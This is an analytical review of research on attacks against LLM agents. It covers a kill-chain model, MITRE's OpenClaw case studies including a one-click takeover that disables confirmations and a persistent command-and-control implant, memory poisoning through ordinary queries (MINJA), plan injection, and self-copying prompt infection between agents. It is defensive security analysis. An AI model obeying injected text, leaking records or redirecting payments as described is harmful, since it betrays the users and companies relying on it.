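Piccardo, Italiano and Martino of Luiss University in Rome built a model around the agent's decisions in *The Agentic Kill Chain*, which they presented at an Italian cybersecurity conference in February 2026. They start from the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a description of decision-making from military strategy in which someone takes in a situation, interprets it, chooses a response and acts, then observes the result and starts again. They match four classes of threat to this loop and give each class a formal goal.

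In Semantic Infection, the attacker targets observation. They try to maximise *p*(payload ∈ *C*ₜ), the probability that hostile content is in the agent's context *C* at time *t*, without anyone recognising it as hostile. This class includes injected emails and web pages, and false entries in a document index.

In the Cognitive Compromise stage, the attacker targets the agent's orientation and decision. An uncorrupted agent applies a function *f*: (*S*, *G*, *M*) → *A*, which turns its current state *S*, goal *G* and memory *M* into a plan of action *A*. The attacker tries to change this function to *f*′, whose plans serve the attacker but still look ordinary to a filter or human reviewer.

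Agency Propagation attacks the act stage, which the authors limit to interactions with other agents. They model the agents as a network 𝒢, linked by trust relationships. The attacker tries to maximise σ(𝒢, *v*₀, *t*), the number of agents compromised *t* steps after the first victim, *v*₀.

Systemic Execution is the lasting harm, such as an irreversible payment. The paper represents it as a change in the state of the world from *S* to *S*′. It corresponds to "impact", a stage the paper adds because the original loop has no equivalent.

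The notation makes the definitions more exact, but the paper doesn't estimate any of the quantities, so its formal model makes no predictions. The notation also conflicts with the text in one place. The paper first defines a successful infection as one that influences the language model's output, but its worked example counts an infection as successful once the hostile text is in the context. An agent that reads an attack and ignores it would therefore count as infected in the example, but not under the definition.

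The example, an invented fraud called "The Poisoned Concierge", begins when a personal agent reads an email confirming a trip to a conference. The email contains instructions in its accessibility metadata, the hidden labels that help screen readers describe a page to blind users. The agent adopts a new goal of saving money by using a "Verification Wallet". It has no banking tools, so it splits the request into three harmless-looking messages about a balance, a limit and a transfer, and sends them through a logistics agent to a financial agent. The financial agent trusts messages from authenticated agents, so it combines the requests and makes a cryptocurrency payment to the attacker. The logs show only authorised agents using their normal permissions.

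Piccardo and colleagues say this "forensic trace analysis" validates their framework, but they describe no working system, no model that received the email and no test logs. A constructed scenario can show that the four classes fit together and that an analyst could use them to describe an attack from start to finish, but not that a model would follow the hidden labels, that the financial agent would reassemble the request, or that existing controls would miss the payment. The last claim looks doubtful because many payment systems already flag a first transfer to an unknown recipient, whatever the reason for it.

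The scenario also can't show that the Agentic Kill Chain explains more than its rivals, because the fraud was written to fit the model's classes. The paper compares the model only with models of network intrusion. The promptware chain would describe the same fraud fairly well as initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and an action on the objective. It would explain less about how the agent came to pursue the wrong goal, and that explanation is the main attraction of the Agentic Kill Chain.

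### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

The open-source assistant OpenClaw takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and carries them out using its user's files, accounts and programs. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation*, dated 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) examined four cases from the previous two weeks, all the work of security researchers.

In the first case, from 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services from the configuration file and use the chat window to gain full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran. A day later, a skill with a hidden malicious prompt appeared. Its makers had exploited flaws in the skill registry to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports over 4,000 downloads in an hour but doesn't make clear whether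 these were real installations or an inflated count.

The third case, from 1 February, needed one click on a crafted link. Within milliseconds, the web page behind the link connected to OpenClaw on the victim's machine, turned off user confirmation for actions, and made the agent run its commands directly on the machine instead of in the container.

In the fourth case, from 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer turned an OpenClaw agent into a remotely controlled implant. The agent read a web page with hidden text that imitated its own control markers, and the model ran a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, the script wrote the attacker's instructions to a file called HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw included them in later prompts, so the agent kept waiting for commands from HiddenLayer's server.

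MITRE assigned 14 techniques and sub-techniques to weaknesses in OpenClaw, under nine tactics.

| Tactic | Techniques MITRE assigned | Weakness in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application; Drive-by Compromise; AI Supply Chain Compromise (software, model) | Web results, messages and skills could carry instructions, and skills ran with the agent's full privileges |
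| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection; User Execution: Malicious Link | The agent carried out instructions it found in outside content |
| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory stored web text and the user's commands alike, with no expiry date |
| Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host | Commands could run outside the container |
| Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration | An attacker could turn off the agent's security features |
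| Credential Access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | One agent had access to files, passwords and the network, with no barriers between them |
| Collection | Data from AI Services | The agent could use credentials and send data out without approval |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | The agent chose tools on the basis of untrusted memories |
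| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The agent could delete files without approval |

The table does not cover every stage of the attacks. It has no row for Command and Control, although the fourth case is named after it. ATLAS has a suitable technique, AI Agent (T0108), and PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, lists an OpenClaw case under it. MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but does not identify them, and it adds that attackers or researchers had already used all the techniques elsewhere. "Unique" may mean only that the investigation led MITRE to add them to ATLAS.

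MITRE combined the cases in a graph of attack paths. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the team used this graph to find "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". However, the investigation describes the techniques it lists as the most common ones: direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. A choke point is a step that an attacker can't avoid, and a common technique isn't necessarily one. For example, the attacker in MITRE's account of the one-click attack never injects a prompt, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would have stopped at most three of the four attacks.

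Running commands through the agent comes closer to being a choke point, because all four cases led to it. A firm limit on which commands an agent may run would probably have reduced the damage in each, but four demonstrations are too few to tell whether this holds for other attacks on OpenClaw. In the first case, an intruder who only wanted the passwords could have read them from the configuration file and left without running commands through the agent.

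MITRE offered no countermeasures for malicious links, escape from the container or changes to the configuration. It lists all three as "still under investigation", although configuration changes are among the common techniques. OpenClaw's community threat model, which also builds on ATLAS, excludes public internet exposure and attack chains that use only prompt injection and don't bypass a security boundary, so users can't assume that the project will treat every attack route as a flaw. The first of MITRE's cases started with public internet exposure.

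Malicious skills have also turned up outside demonstrations. In *Securing Agentic AI*, the security consultancy NCC Group reports finding skills that gave remote attackers command-line access to the OpenClaw server. OpenClaw then added a scanner that uses language models to look for such skills, but NCC Group says the scanner had trouble telling detailed instructions from prompt injection and raised many false alarms.

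### How the stages match ATLAS tactics

A team that uses either kill chain alongside ATLAS has to translate between them, and the same stage name can refer to different steps. For example, Brodt and colleagues classify prompt injection as Initial Access, while MITRE classifies delivering the text as Initial Access and the injection itself as Execution.

| Stage | Closest ATLAS tactics | Fit |
|---|---|---|
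| **Promptware Kill Chain** | | |
| Initial Access | Initial Access, Execution | Good, but split in two |
| Privilege Escalation | Privilege Escalation | Partial: a jailbreak changes what the model is willing to do, while Escape to Host changes what it can reach |
| Reconnaissance | Discovery | Good, despite the different name |
| Persistence | Persistence | Good for poisoned memory; an email waiting in a mailbox is closer to Initial Access |
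| Command and Control | Command and Control | Good |
| Lateral Movement | Lateral Movement | Partial: ATLAS's July 2026 file has no technique specifically for one agent misleading another |
| Actions on Objective | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | Good, but spread over three tactics |
| **Agentic Kill Chain** | | |
| Semantic Infection | Initial Access, Execution, Persistence | Good, but spread over three tactics |
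| Cognitive Compromise | None | Context poisoning covers altered memory, but no tactic covers an altered goal or plan |
| Agency Propagation | Lateral Movement | Partial, for the same reason as above |
| Systemic Execution | Exfiltration, Impact | Good; unrelated to the Execution tactic |

Several ATLAS tactics have no stage of their own in either model. Brodt and colleagues deliberately spread evasion across the stages of their model. The omission of Credential Access is more serious, because both models trace an attack through the agent, and stolen passwords can let the attacker continue without the agent.

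Resource Development, the attacker's preparation, is missing too. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record divides HiddenLayer's attack into 18 steps, five of which fall under Resource Development, more than under any other tactic. A company can rarely see this work because it happens on someone else's computer, so leaving it out does little harm in a model meant for monitoring one's own agents. The omission matters more to those who run skill registries, where attackers publish what they have prepared.

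### Attacks that do not follow the order

In the Lockheed Martin team's model, an attacker has to complete every stage, so the team could claim that one working defence defeats an intrusion. Attacks on agents don't meet that condition. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and their own cases support this. They offer the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid classification.

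| Stage | Cases that include it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Initial Access | 36 |
| Privilege Escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and Control | 2 |
| Lateral Movement | 11 |
| Actions on Objective | 36 |

A perfect defence against command and control would have affected two of these attacks, while a perfect defence against lateral movement would have affected 11. Only the first and last stages appear in every attack. The figure for privilege escalation is probably too high, because the coding is looser than the stage's definition. For instance, the privilege escalation entry for an attack on Google's Gemini is "zero-click RAG", which describes an attack that needs no action from the user and may not involve a jailbreak.

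Stages can also happen at the same time. In the Google Assistant attack, the text of one calendar invitation contained a new role for the model, an instruction to wait for an ordinary phrase from the user, and the action to take after that phrase. Initial access and privilege escalation happened together, so a defender would have had no time between them to detect the attack.

The order of the stages can also change. Privilege escalation comes second in the promptware chain, but it is the last step in PromptRiskDB's copy of the one-click OpenClaw case, after the attacker had turned off the user's confirmations. Other attacks repeat stages. In October 2024, a researcher planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it repeatedly return to a web page for new commands, and each visit brought in new hostile text. An attack that spreads between agents starts again with initial access at each new agent.

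A fixed sequence can therefore mislead. Suppose the help desk's security team writes a rule that raises an alarm only after injection, then persistence, then lateral movement. A single email that gets the mail agent to leak what is already in its context would never trigger the alarm. The team also couldn't conclude that the attack was still at an early stage because there was no lateral movement.

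Defenders of staged models can reply that a stage can be a place where a defence could act, whatever came before, rather than a point in time. ATT&CK already treats its tactics this way, and the order of a particular attack can go into a separate record. *Attack Flow v3* (2022), from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre within MITRE, is a data format for such records. Analysts use it to record the sequence of actions in one incident, not to predict how the next attack will go. The Center suggests that responders use these flows to see where their defences failed and where they worked. Oeltjenbruns's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* (April 2026) records HiddenLayer's attack as a flow.

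This reply justifies using the stages as a planning tool. Brodt and colleagues sorted existing defences by their stages and found three kinds against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. This finding is useful even if attacks never follow the order. But a stage is an opportunity only if the defender can intervene before the next one. When a model reads an email, drops its old goal and forms a new plan in a single run, that counts as two or three stages in the two kill chains, but the surrounding software has access only to the input and output text.

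At the help desk, software can interrupt an attack when an email enters the mail agent's context, an agent writes to the shared store, the planning agent assigns a task, the records agent runs a query, or the mail agent sends a reply. These points are the same whatever order an attacker reaches them in. The query and the reply deserve the most attention, because every case in the promptware collection ends with a harmful action or output, and nobody has a reliable way to keep hostile text out of an agent's context.

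Piccardo and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, which they call circuit breakers, as a last resort. A wallet might block any payment over a certain amount without a second approval. They argue that even an attacker who controls every agent in a system can't get past such a limit, because it doesn't depend on the agents' output. This holds only if the attacker can't change the limit itself. OpenClaw asked users to confirm actions, but in the one-click attack, the attacker could reach the setting that controlled this and turned it off.

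## Attacks on an agent's reasoning

In a reasoning-layer attack, the attacker changes an agent's goal, plan, beliefs or memory, and the agent then chooses the harmful action. A payment limit outside the agents works the same way whatever made them attempt a payment, but a team that wants to record the attack in a catalogue or undo its effects needs to know why they attempted it.

Researchers draw the boundaries of this layer differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, with separate Cognitive and Memory layers. Piccardo and colleagues instead put state, goal and memory into a single function that produces a plan. The language model receives everything as text in one context, and neither division matches separate compartments inside it. The goal, the plan and a remembered fact differ mainly in who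 wrote them, where the software keeps them and for how long.

### What an attacker can change

At the three-agent help desk, the planning agent's goal comes from the developer's instructions and the customer's complaint. An outsider controls only the text of an email, but might write a billing complaint so that it appears to be part of a security audit that requires the agents to collect customer records. The planning agent would then assign lookups for the audit instead of the complaint. Each query may look ordinary in the logs, but a reviewer could notice that the queries no longer match the complaint that opened the case.

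An attacker can also change the agent's plan, the list of steps towards its goal, without changing the goal. For example, the planning agent might still intend to resolve the complaint but first send the customer's record to an outside address for "verification". The attacker can either get the agent to write this step or edit the stored plan directly. If the software logs every version of the plan, an investigator can see when the step appeared. A direct edit leaves another trace, because the stored plan differs from the one the model wrote.

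Beliefs are what an agent takes to be true from the material it reads. An attacker can plant false ones by controlling a document, a web page or a database field. Suppose the attacker sends an email in a customer's name with a false new postal address. The agents update the record and later post a refund cheque to the attacker, while their goal and plan stay the same. The run looks correct in the logs, and only a check with the real customer would reveal the error.

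An agent's memory can carry a false belief, an instruction or a changed plan into later cases. The attacker controls what the agent decides to save or, in some attacks, the memory store itself. The attack leaves a trace in two parts, a write to memory and a later read, which may occur weeks apart in different customers' cases. An investigator who looks at only one case will probably miss the connection.

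Finally, an attacker can influence which tool the agent chooses, through a poisoned tool description or an email that persuades the records agent to export a whole table when it only needed to look up one customer. This attack leaves the clearest trace of the five because the software must at least handle, if not log, a call containing the tool's name and inputs, though the call doesn't reveal why the agent chose that tool.

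### Commands, false facts and lasting changes

Descriptions of these attacks often fail to distinguish three cases that need different defences. An attacker might, for example, want a refund that the help desk owes to someone else.

The attacker could email a command to pay the refund into their own account. This is ordinary prompt injection, and a defence that kept the mail agent from following instructions in emails would stop the theft.

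The attacker could instead email the company in the customer's name, saying that the customer has changed banks. As with the fraudster's account number on an invoice, this false information leads the agents to pay the wrong person without any injected command. An instruction filter would not flag the email, because real customers send similar ones every day. The company would need to confirm the change by calling a phone number it already had.

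The attacker could also use a hostile email to get the planning agent to adopt a new step for refunds, such as checking each account number against a "registry" that the attacker runs. The agent would keep following this step after the email had left its context. Deleting the email would not remove the step, so the company would have to find and repair the plan.

These cases can overlap. A command can cause a lasting change of plan, and a false fact can last just as long if an agent saves it. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the text worked as an instruction or as evidence, and how long its effect lasted. Chu's survey classifies attacks by duration. Its first three classes cover attacks that take effect within a single run of the model, those that last a session, and those that continue across sessions. A fourth class covers attacks hidden in a model's weights or training data,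 and harmful behaviour with no identifiable hostile input. Chu counts an attack as lasting across sessions only if it involves a write to memory, so investigators can look for that write.

Among the 116 papers in the survey, which runs to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks in the cross-session class or the fourth class. Chu classified the papers without a second reviewer, so the exact counts are uncertain. But if the finding is roughly right, an agent's good score on a security benchmark is weak evidence about whether a false record saved today could mislead it next month.

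### Rules for telling the cases apart

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) give explicit rules in *Agents of Chaos* for separating instruction hijacking from the manipulation of goals, tasks and plans. They collected 186 candidate sources using Google Scholar, a preprint server, citation searches and material such as security advisories and incident reports, and kept 98 published by July 2026. Each source had to describe a concrete attack path, a security effect or a safeguard in enough technical detail. They excluded ordinary model errors and speculation that gave no specific attack path.

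Two coders reviewed the sources independently, and a resolver settled their disagreements by checking the source documents. The reviewers assigned each of the 284 attacks in the final list to exactly one of eight classes, based on the attack's decisive cause. Three of these classes matter most for an agent's reasoning.

| Class | When an attack belongs to it | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
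| Prompt injection and action hijacking | It works by breaking the boundary between instructions and data | 57 | 38 |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | It could not work without poisoned memory or a poisoned retrieval store | 34 | 21 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | It manipulates the choice of goal, the state of the task or the planning logic, beyond ordinary obedience to an injected instruction | 11 | 4 |

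The review classifies an attack by its cause, even when its effect appears elsewhere. In one of its worked examples, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates) took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder filed it under tool attacks and the other under backdoors. The resolver chose backdoors, because the tool was only where the damage became visible. By the same reasoning, an email that orders an agent to drop its task and start another is prompt injection, even though it changes the agent's goal. The planning class covers attacks such as redirecting a legitimate task through steps that each look valid but together do harm.

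The rules don't clearly classify false information that an agent reads once and never saves. The bank-account email contains no injected command, doesn't depend on stored memory and leaves the planning logic intact. Truong-Le and colleagues write that attackers can turn untrusted data into "operational instructions, evidence, authority, or permission", which suggests that they would classify the email as prompt injection. That category would then include both commands that an agent obeys and false facts that it relies on, although a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

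The counts depend on two coders, who agreed much better on how to classify an attack than on what counts as a separate one. They chose the same class for 79 per cent of the 159 attacks that both had found and classified. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when coders agree completely, was 0.75, which is fairly good. But of the 367 different attacks they listed between them, only 164 were on both lists.

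The figure of 11 planning attacks, in particular, may be too low. The reviewers' published search terms include "memory poisoning", "tool poisoning" and "prompt injection" but neither "goal" nor "planning", so the reviewers may have missed studies that use those words to describe such attacks. They also warn that their numbers measure what researchers have written about, not how often attacks happen.

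Their data suggest that agents are poorly defended against attacks with lasting effects. The sources match safeguards to attacks in 660 pairs but test only 278 of them, and the reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32. Of the 452 safeguards, 14 repair a compromised state, for example by cleaning an agent's memory, and two deal with recovery after an incident. Most of the rest try to prevent or detect an attack, which doesn't help a company that discovers a false memory weeks after an agent saved it.

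### Poisoning memory through ordinary queries

An outsider may be able to poison an agent's memory store without direct access to it. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested one such attack, MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). The attacker only sends queries and reads the answers, as any user could. The attack requires an agent whose users share one memory. The agent saves past queries along with its reasoning, then retrieves the most similar records as examples when a new query arrives.

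In the medical version, the attacker asks ordinary questions about one patient and adds a false claim that the patient's data are now under another patient's number. The agent reasons from this claim and saves the result. The attacker repeats the process, shortening the claim each time, until the agent saves records that pair a normal question with reasoning about the wrong patient. When a doctor later asks an ordinary question about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records and may reason the same way.

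The researchers tested three agents on four datasets. For each combination of agent, model and dataset, they used nine pairs of a victim term and its false replacement. They asked 30 test questions per pair, or ten for the exam questions, for a total of 1,260.

| Agent and task | What the attack swaps | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III hospital records | One patient for another | GPT-4 | 57.0% |
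| EHRAgent, eICU hospital records | One medication for another | GPT-4 | 90.0% |
| RAP, simulated online shop | One product for another | GPT-4 | 77.4% |
| RAP, simulated online shop | One product for another | GPT-4o | 98.9% |
| Question-answering agent, exam questions | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4 | 68.9% |
| Question-answering agent, exam questions | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4o | 68.9% |

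On average, 98.2 per cent of the attack queries planted a malicious record, and 76.8 per cent of the later test questions led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning. The medical and shopping agents performed almost as well as before on questions unrelated to the victim term, so a company would be unlikely to notice the attack by monitoring overall quality.

These rates come from agents with few other records in memory. The shopping and exam agents started with empty memories and the medical agent with four records, and the researchers mixed in only 30 to 50 harmless queries per pair. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 in a smaller test, success on the patient swaps fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent, though it stayed above 80 per cent for medications and products. A hospital agent with years of saved queries might therefore be much harder to attack with some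 versions of the method, but the test stopped at 100 harmless queries, which is too few to tell.

Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o review queries to detect the malicious ones. With a prompt written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 on the patient data and 130 of 135 on the medication data, but none in the shop or the exam. With a general prompt to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 in the shop and 29 of 90 in the exam. It caught 123 of 135 on the patient data but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. The researchers conclude that this kind of detection is fundamentally limited. Their results on the medication data are a little more encouraging, since the general prompt caught 121 of 135 malicious queries and flagged only three of 50 harmless ones.

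Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack in its basic form. The researchers object that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but they didn't test this. Even if they are right, separate memories would still be a considerable improvement, because the attack would require a stolen account instead of being open to every user.

### Changing the plan of a web agent

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar et al., 2025) studies agents that browse the web for a user. It defines the agent's context at time *t* as *c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ), where *p* is the user's request, *d* is outside data such as web pages, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the history of earlier steps. Prompt injection alters *p* or *d*, and memory injection alters *h*. Some agents also keep a plan, *P*, in the context. In plan injection, the attacker adds steps to *P* and changes nothing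 else.

They compared two open-source agents. Browser-use chooses one step at a time based on the request and its history. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of steps and a separate component that carries them out in the browser. After each step, the planner compares progress with the plan. GPT-4o made the decisions in both agents, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini operated the browser.

The wording of the added step made a large difference. Some steps were unrelated to the user's request, and others shared its topic. In a chained injection, intermediate steps lead from the request to the harmful act, and each gives some reason for the next. If a user wants a recipe, for example, the plan might go on to find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is nearest, and send that address to an outside site.

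To compare different kinds of harm, the researchers gave Agent-E 15 tasks in each of four categories and ran each task five times, which makes 75 runs per category. Steps on the user's topic made it express the attacker's opinion in 94.7 per cent of runs and recommend the attacker's product in 78.7 per cent, but give a false answer to a factual question in only 18.7 per cent. They made it leak private data in 35.6 per cent, and chained steps raised this to 53.3 per cent. The 35.6 per cent figure can't come from 75 runs, since 26 successes would give 34.7 per cent and 27 would give 36.0. It fits 16 out of 45, so the privacy tests may have been smaller than the paper's description implies.

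The low rate for false facts does not mean the help desk would be safe from the bank-account email. One test question asked which country has the largest population, which a model can answer from its training or check on the web, but neither source would tell it a customer's bank account details. The opinion tasks may be a closer comparison, because the agent also had nothing firm to contradict the attacker with in those tasks.

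In a second test, which used 45 web tasks, the attacks were meant to steal the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, both prompt injection and plan injection succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on both agents. The researchers then added safety guidelines to the developer's instructions, and put tags around web content with a warning to treat it as data. On Agent-E, these defences sharply reduced the success rate of prompt injection, but a single chained plan injection still succeeded in 46 per cent of cases. The corresponding attack on Browser-use's memory succeeded in 63 per cent.

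Patlan and colleagues present this as evidence that plan injection bypasses defences against prompt injection. It does, but the comparison favours plan injection because the tags covered only web content, while the attacker's steps were already in the plan, which the agent treats as its own work. The attacker also needed write access to the stored plan, which someone who only publishes a web page doesn't have. The experiments inserted the steps directly and didn't show how an outsider would get them into the plan.

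An attacker could plausibly get this access, however. The researchers mention malicious browser extensions, unprotected files on a user's device, and a publicly accessible DeepSeek database that exposed chat contexts and access keys. In earlier work, they sent messages that poisoned the shared history of ElizaOS, a platform for agents that handle cryptocurrency, and the agent later redirected other users' transfers. A company could detect edits to a stored plan by checking that it still matches what the planner wrote, but this would not catch a bad step that the planner itself wrote after reading a hostile page.

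Newer models have replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so both papers show that the attacks can work but not how often they would succeed against a current model. Better models won't necessarily resist the attacks. Patlan and colleagues say their first tests with stronger reasoning models suggest lower success rates, but in MINJA's shopping tests GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4. A model that learns better from examples in its context may also learn better from malicious ones.

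### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the software can log this text. An investigator can use it as evidence of whether the agent obeyed a command, believed a false fact or followed a changed plan, but it isn't a record of what determined the action.

A model generates its reasoning in the same way as its other output, and the reasoning can then influence the next step. However, this process does not ensure that the reasoning includes every influence, or even the most important one. The planning agent could write that it is sending a record "to verify the customer" when a phrase in an email, which its reasoning never mentions, caused it to send the record.

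Attackers can also shape an agent's reasoning. Truong-Le and colleagues note that misleading rationales can undermine approval by a person or another model. In a chained plan injection, the attacker words each step so that the planner could plausibly have written it. In MINJA, the agent itself writes the malicious reasoning, so the saved records have the expected author and format. In either case, the agent would appear from the log to have made a poor decision by itself.

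The log may also be incomplete. The MITRE ATLAS entry Manipulate User LLM Chat History (T0092) covers attackers who delete or edit messages to hide their actions. MITRE adds that chat programs often load the history only once, when the user opens a conversation, so they may not display a prompt that an attacker injects later.

A log may show that the planning agent wrote, "The customer's account has changed, so the refund goes to the new one." The agent may have relied on a false email, followed an instruction to give this explanation, or used a false note from memory. An investigator needs the full context at that step, the origin of each piece of text, the versions of the plan, and the memory store's read and write history to tell which of these happened.

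An investigator can get stronger evidence by replaying the step with and without the suspect text and checking whether the action changes. One replay of each version is not enough, because the same attack can fail by chance. In the patient-record tests, poisoned memory produced the attacker's reasoning for only 57 per cent of questions. The comparison can show that the text mattered, but not how. To test whether the agent needed a command, the investigator could replace the instruction with a plain statement of the same facts and run the step again. If the agent still takes the action, the command probably wasn't necessary.

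The same limit applies to the experiments. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent's response contained the target reasoning, whether or not the agent completed its original task. The medical agent's written reasoning is probably a good guide to its actions, because the agent uses it to write the code that searches the database. But the experiments still measured what the agent wrote, and wrong reasoning does not always lead to a wrong prescription. Someone who classifies an attack from logs should record the email, the memory write and the tool call as observed events, and the mechanism that connects them as an inference.

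### Where ATLAS has entries

ATLAS covers commands, retrieved falsehoods and memory fairly well. Its coverage of goals and plans is much thinner.

| What the attacker uses or changes | Closest ATLAS entries | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A command the agent obeys | LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) | Good |
| Beliefs from retrieved documents or databases | Retrieval Content Crafting (T0066); RAG Poisoning (T0070); False RAG Entry Injection (T0071); AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | Good, but T0070 and T0099 each cover both false information and hidden instructions |
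| Beliefs from one email | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Poor: the entry is about malicious prompts, not false statements |
| Memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000) | Good |
| The goal in the developer's instructions | Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Good if the attacker edits the configuration |
| The goal during a task | LLM Prompt Injection (T0051); AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (T0080.001) | Partial: these cover the cause and how long it lasts, but not the changed goal |
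| The plan | AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) | Partial: the general definition fits, but neither sub-technique mentions a plan |
| The choice of tool | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions (T0110.000); LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) | Good |

The retrieval entries differ in ways that matter for an investigation. Retrieval Content Crafting covers writing material that a search will retrieve, and MITRE says it can work without prompt injection. It is therefore the closest match for a false document that contains no commands, although MITRE describes the target as the system's user rather than an agent. False RAG Entry Injection covers hiding a fake document inside a real one, so that the model treats part of a search result as a separate source. An administrator can't delete the fake directly because it has no entry of its own in the database.

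MINJA loosely fits the memory sub-technique. MITRE describes a memory that belongs to one user and that an attacker changes through conversation. Dong and colleagues attacked a memory shared by many users, where the agent saved its own reasoning as an example for later. When memory is shared, a company responding to an attack has to check every user's recent cases, not only those of the person who received the hostile text.

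No technique from T0060 to T0115 specifically covers changing an agent's goal or plan. An analyst can record how the hostile text arrived and which tool the agent used, but has to describe the altered plan in a free-text note. As with agent-to-agent movement, two teams could therefore file the same attack under different entries. MITRE could fix this by adding new techniques or a separate tactic for reasoning.

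## Movement from one agent to another

Agent-to-agent movement is lateral movement in which an attacker uses control of one agent to gain influence over another. The attacker does not need the second agent's credentials. For example, the records agent may run a harmful query under its own login because another agent asked it to. If an intruder instead stole the records agent's database key and queried the database directly, the company could shut them out by revoking the key. In agent-to-agent movement, revoking the key would stop the help desk but leave the attacker in control of the other agent.

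One attack can involve both misleading an agent and using its credentials. A misled records agent might write its key into a case note, and the attacker could then use the key to log in. The company would have to replace the key and find the text that misled the agent.

Attacks can move between agents through shared memory or documents, delegated permissions, a message that the next agent trusts, or a tool server or orchestrator that several agents use. These routes often overlap.

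### A message the next agent trusts

At the three-agent help desk, an attacker from outside sends an email that gets the mail agent to include the attacker's request in its summary. The software puts the summary into the planning agent's context, and the planning agent turns the request into a task. Only text has crossed between the agents. "Trust" means that the software presents the summary as a report from another agent in the system, and nothing checks it before the model reads it. The planning agent needs such reports to do its job, so it can't just ignore them.

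Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested how far hostile text could travel this way by simulating a chain of agents. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and later ones, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on the result. The hostile text contained instructions for each agent to drop its task, do a job suited to its tools, and copy the text into its own output. A comparison version gave the first agent an instruction to pass on but didn't copy itself. They paired 120 user requests with each of three harms: scams, malware links and manipulated content. They also tested data theft, which needed at least three compromised agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the records and one to write code that sent them out.

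When every agent could see the full message history, copying made the first three kinds of attack more effective, by about 14 per cent with GPT-4o and 209 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The simpler version did better at data theft in longer chains, probably because agents that also had to copy the text had more chances to make a mistake. When each agent saw only part of the history, the copying attack succeeded about 20 per cent less often, and the simpler version rarely spread beyond two agents. Self-copying therefore matters most in systems like the help desk, where the records agent sees a task but not the original email.

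The researchers also conclude that GPT-4o resists infection better than GPT-3.5 but does more damage once infected. The claim about resistance is doubtful. They report that GPT-4o ignored 66 per cent of self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9 per cent, but these figures come from a breakdown of the attacks that failed, and elsewhere they describe GPT-3.5 as the more resistant model. The claim about damage has better support, since GPT-3.5 more often garbled the attack text or failed to act on it. A more capable model may simply copy the attack text more accurately.

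Rewriting gives some protection, because a summary may drop the instruction to copy. It gives much less protection against a false statement, such as a claimed change of bank account, because a good summary will include it in the mail agent's own words.

One countermeasure is to tell the receiving model where a message came from. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, but this alone reduced attack success by only 5 per cent. Marking agent text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76 per cent got through after the researchers adapted the hostile text to the marker. Names and markers together stopped all attacks, while names combined with an instruction never to change the user's request let 3 per cent through. The researchers don't report adapting their attack to the combination of names and markers, so it may be less secure than it appears.

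A firmer control would limit what the mail agent's message to the planning agent can contain. The mail agent could pass on a case number, a category from a fixed list and an amount, and the software could reject anything else. An attacker could still get a false amount through but couldn't give the planning agent a new task. The planning agent would know less about each case, and adding a free-text field for comments would remove the protection.

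### Shared memory and documents

Text can also move between agents that never message each other. For example, the planning agent might retrieve a note that the mail agent saved during another case. The planning agent accepts the note because the software loads it as a company record written by a trusted agent.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) recommends labels that stay attached to stored text, because the dangerous read may come much later, during a scheduled task, after a restart or in another agent's session. According to the paper, an ordinary program can safely move a tainted file without interpreting it, but the text becomes dangerous when it returns to a model that still has high-risk tools.

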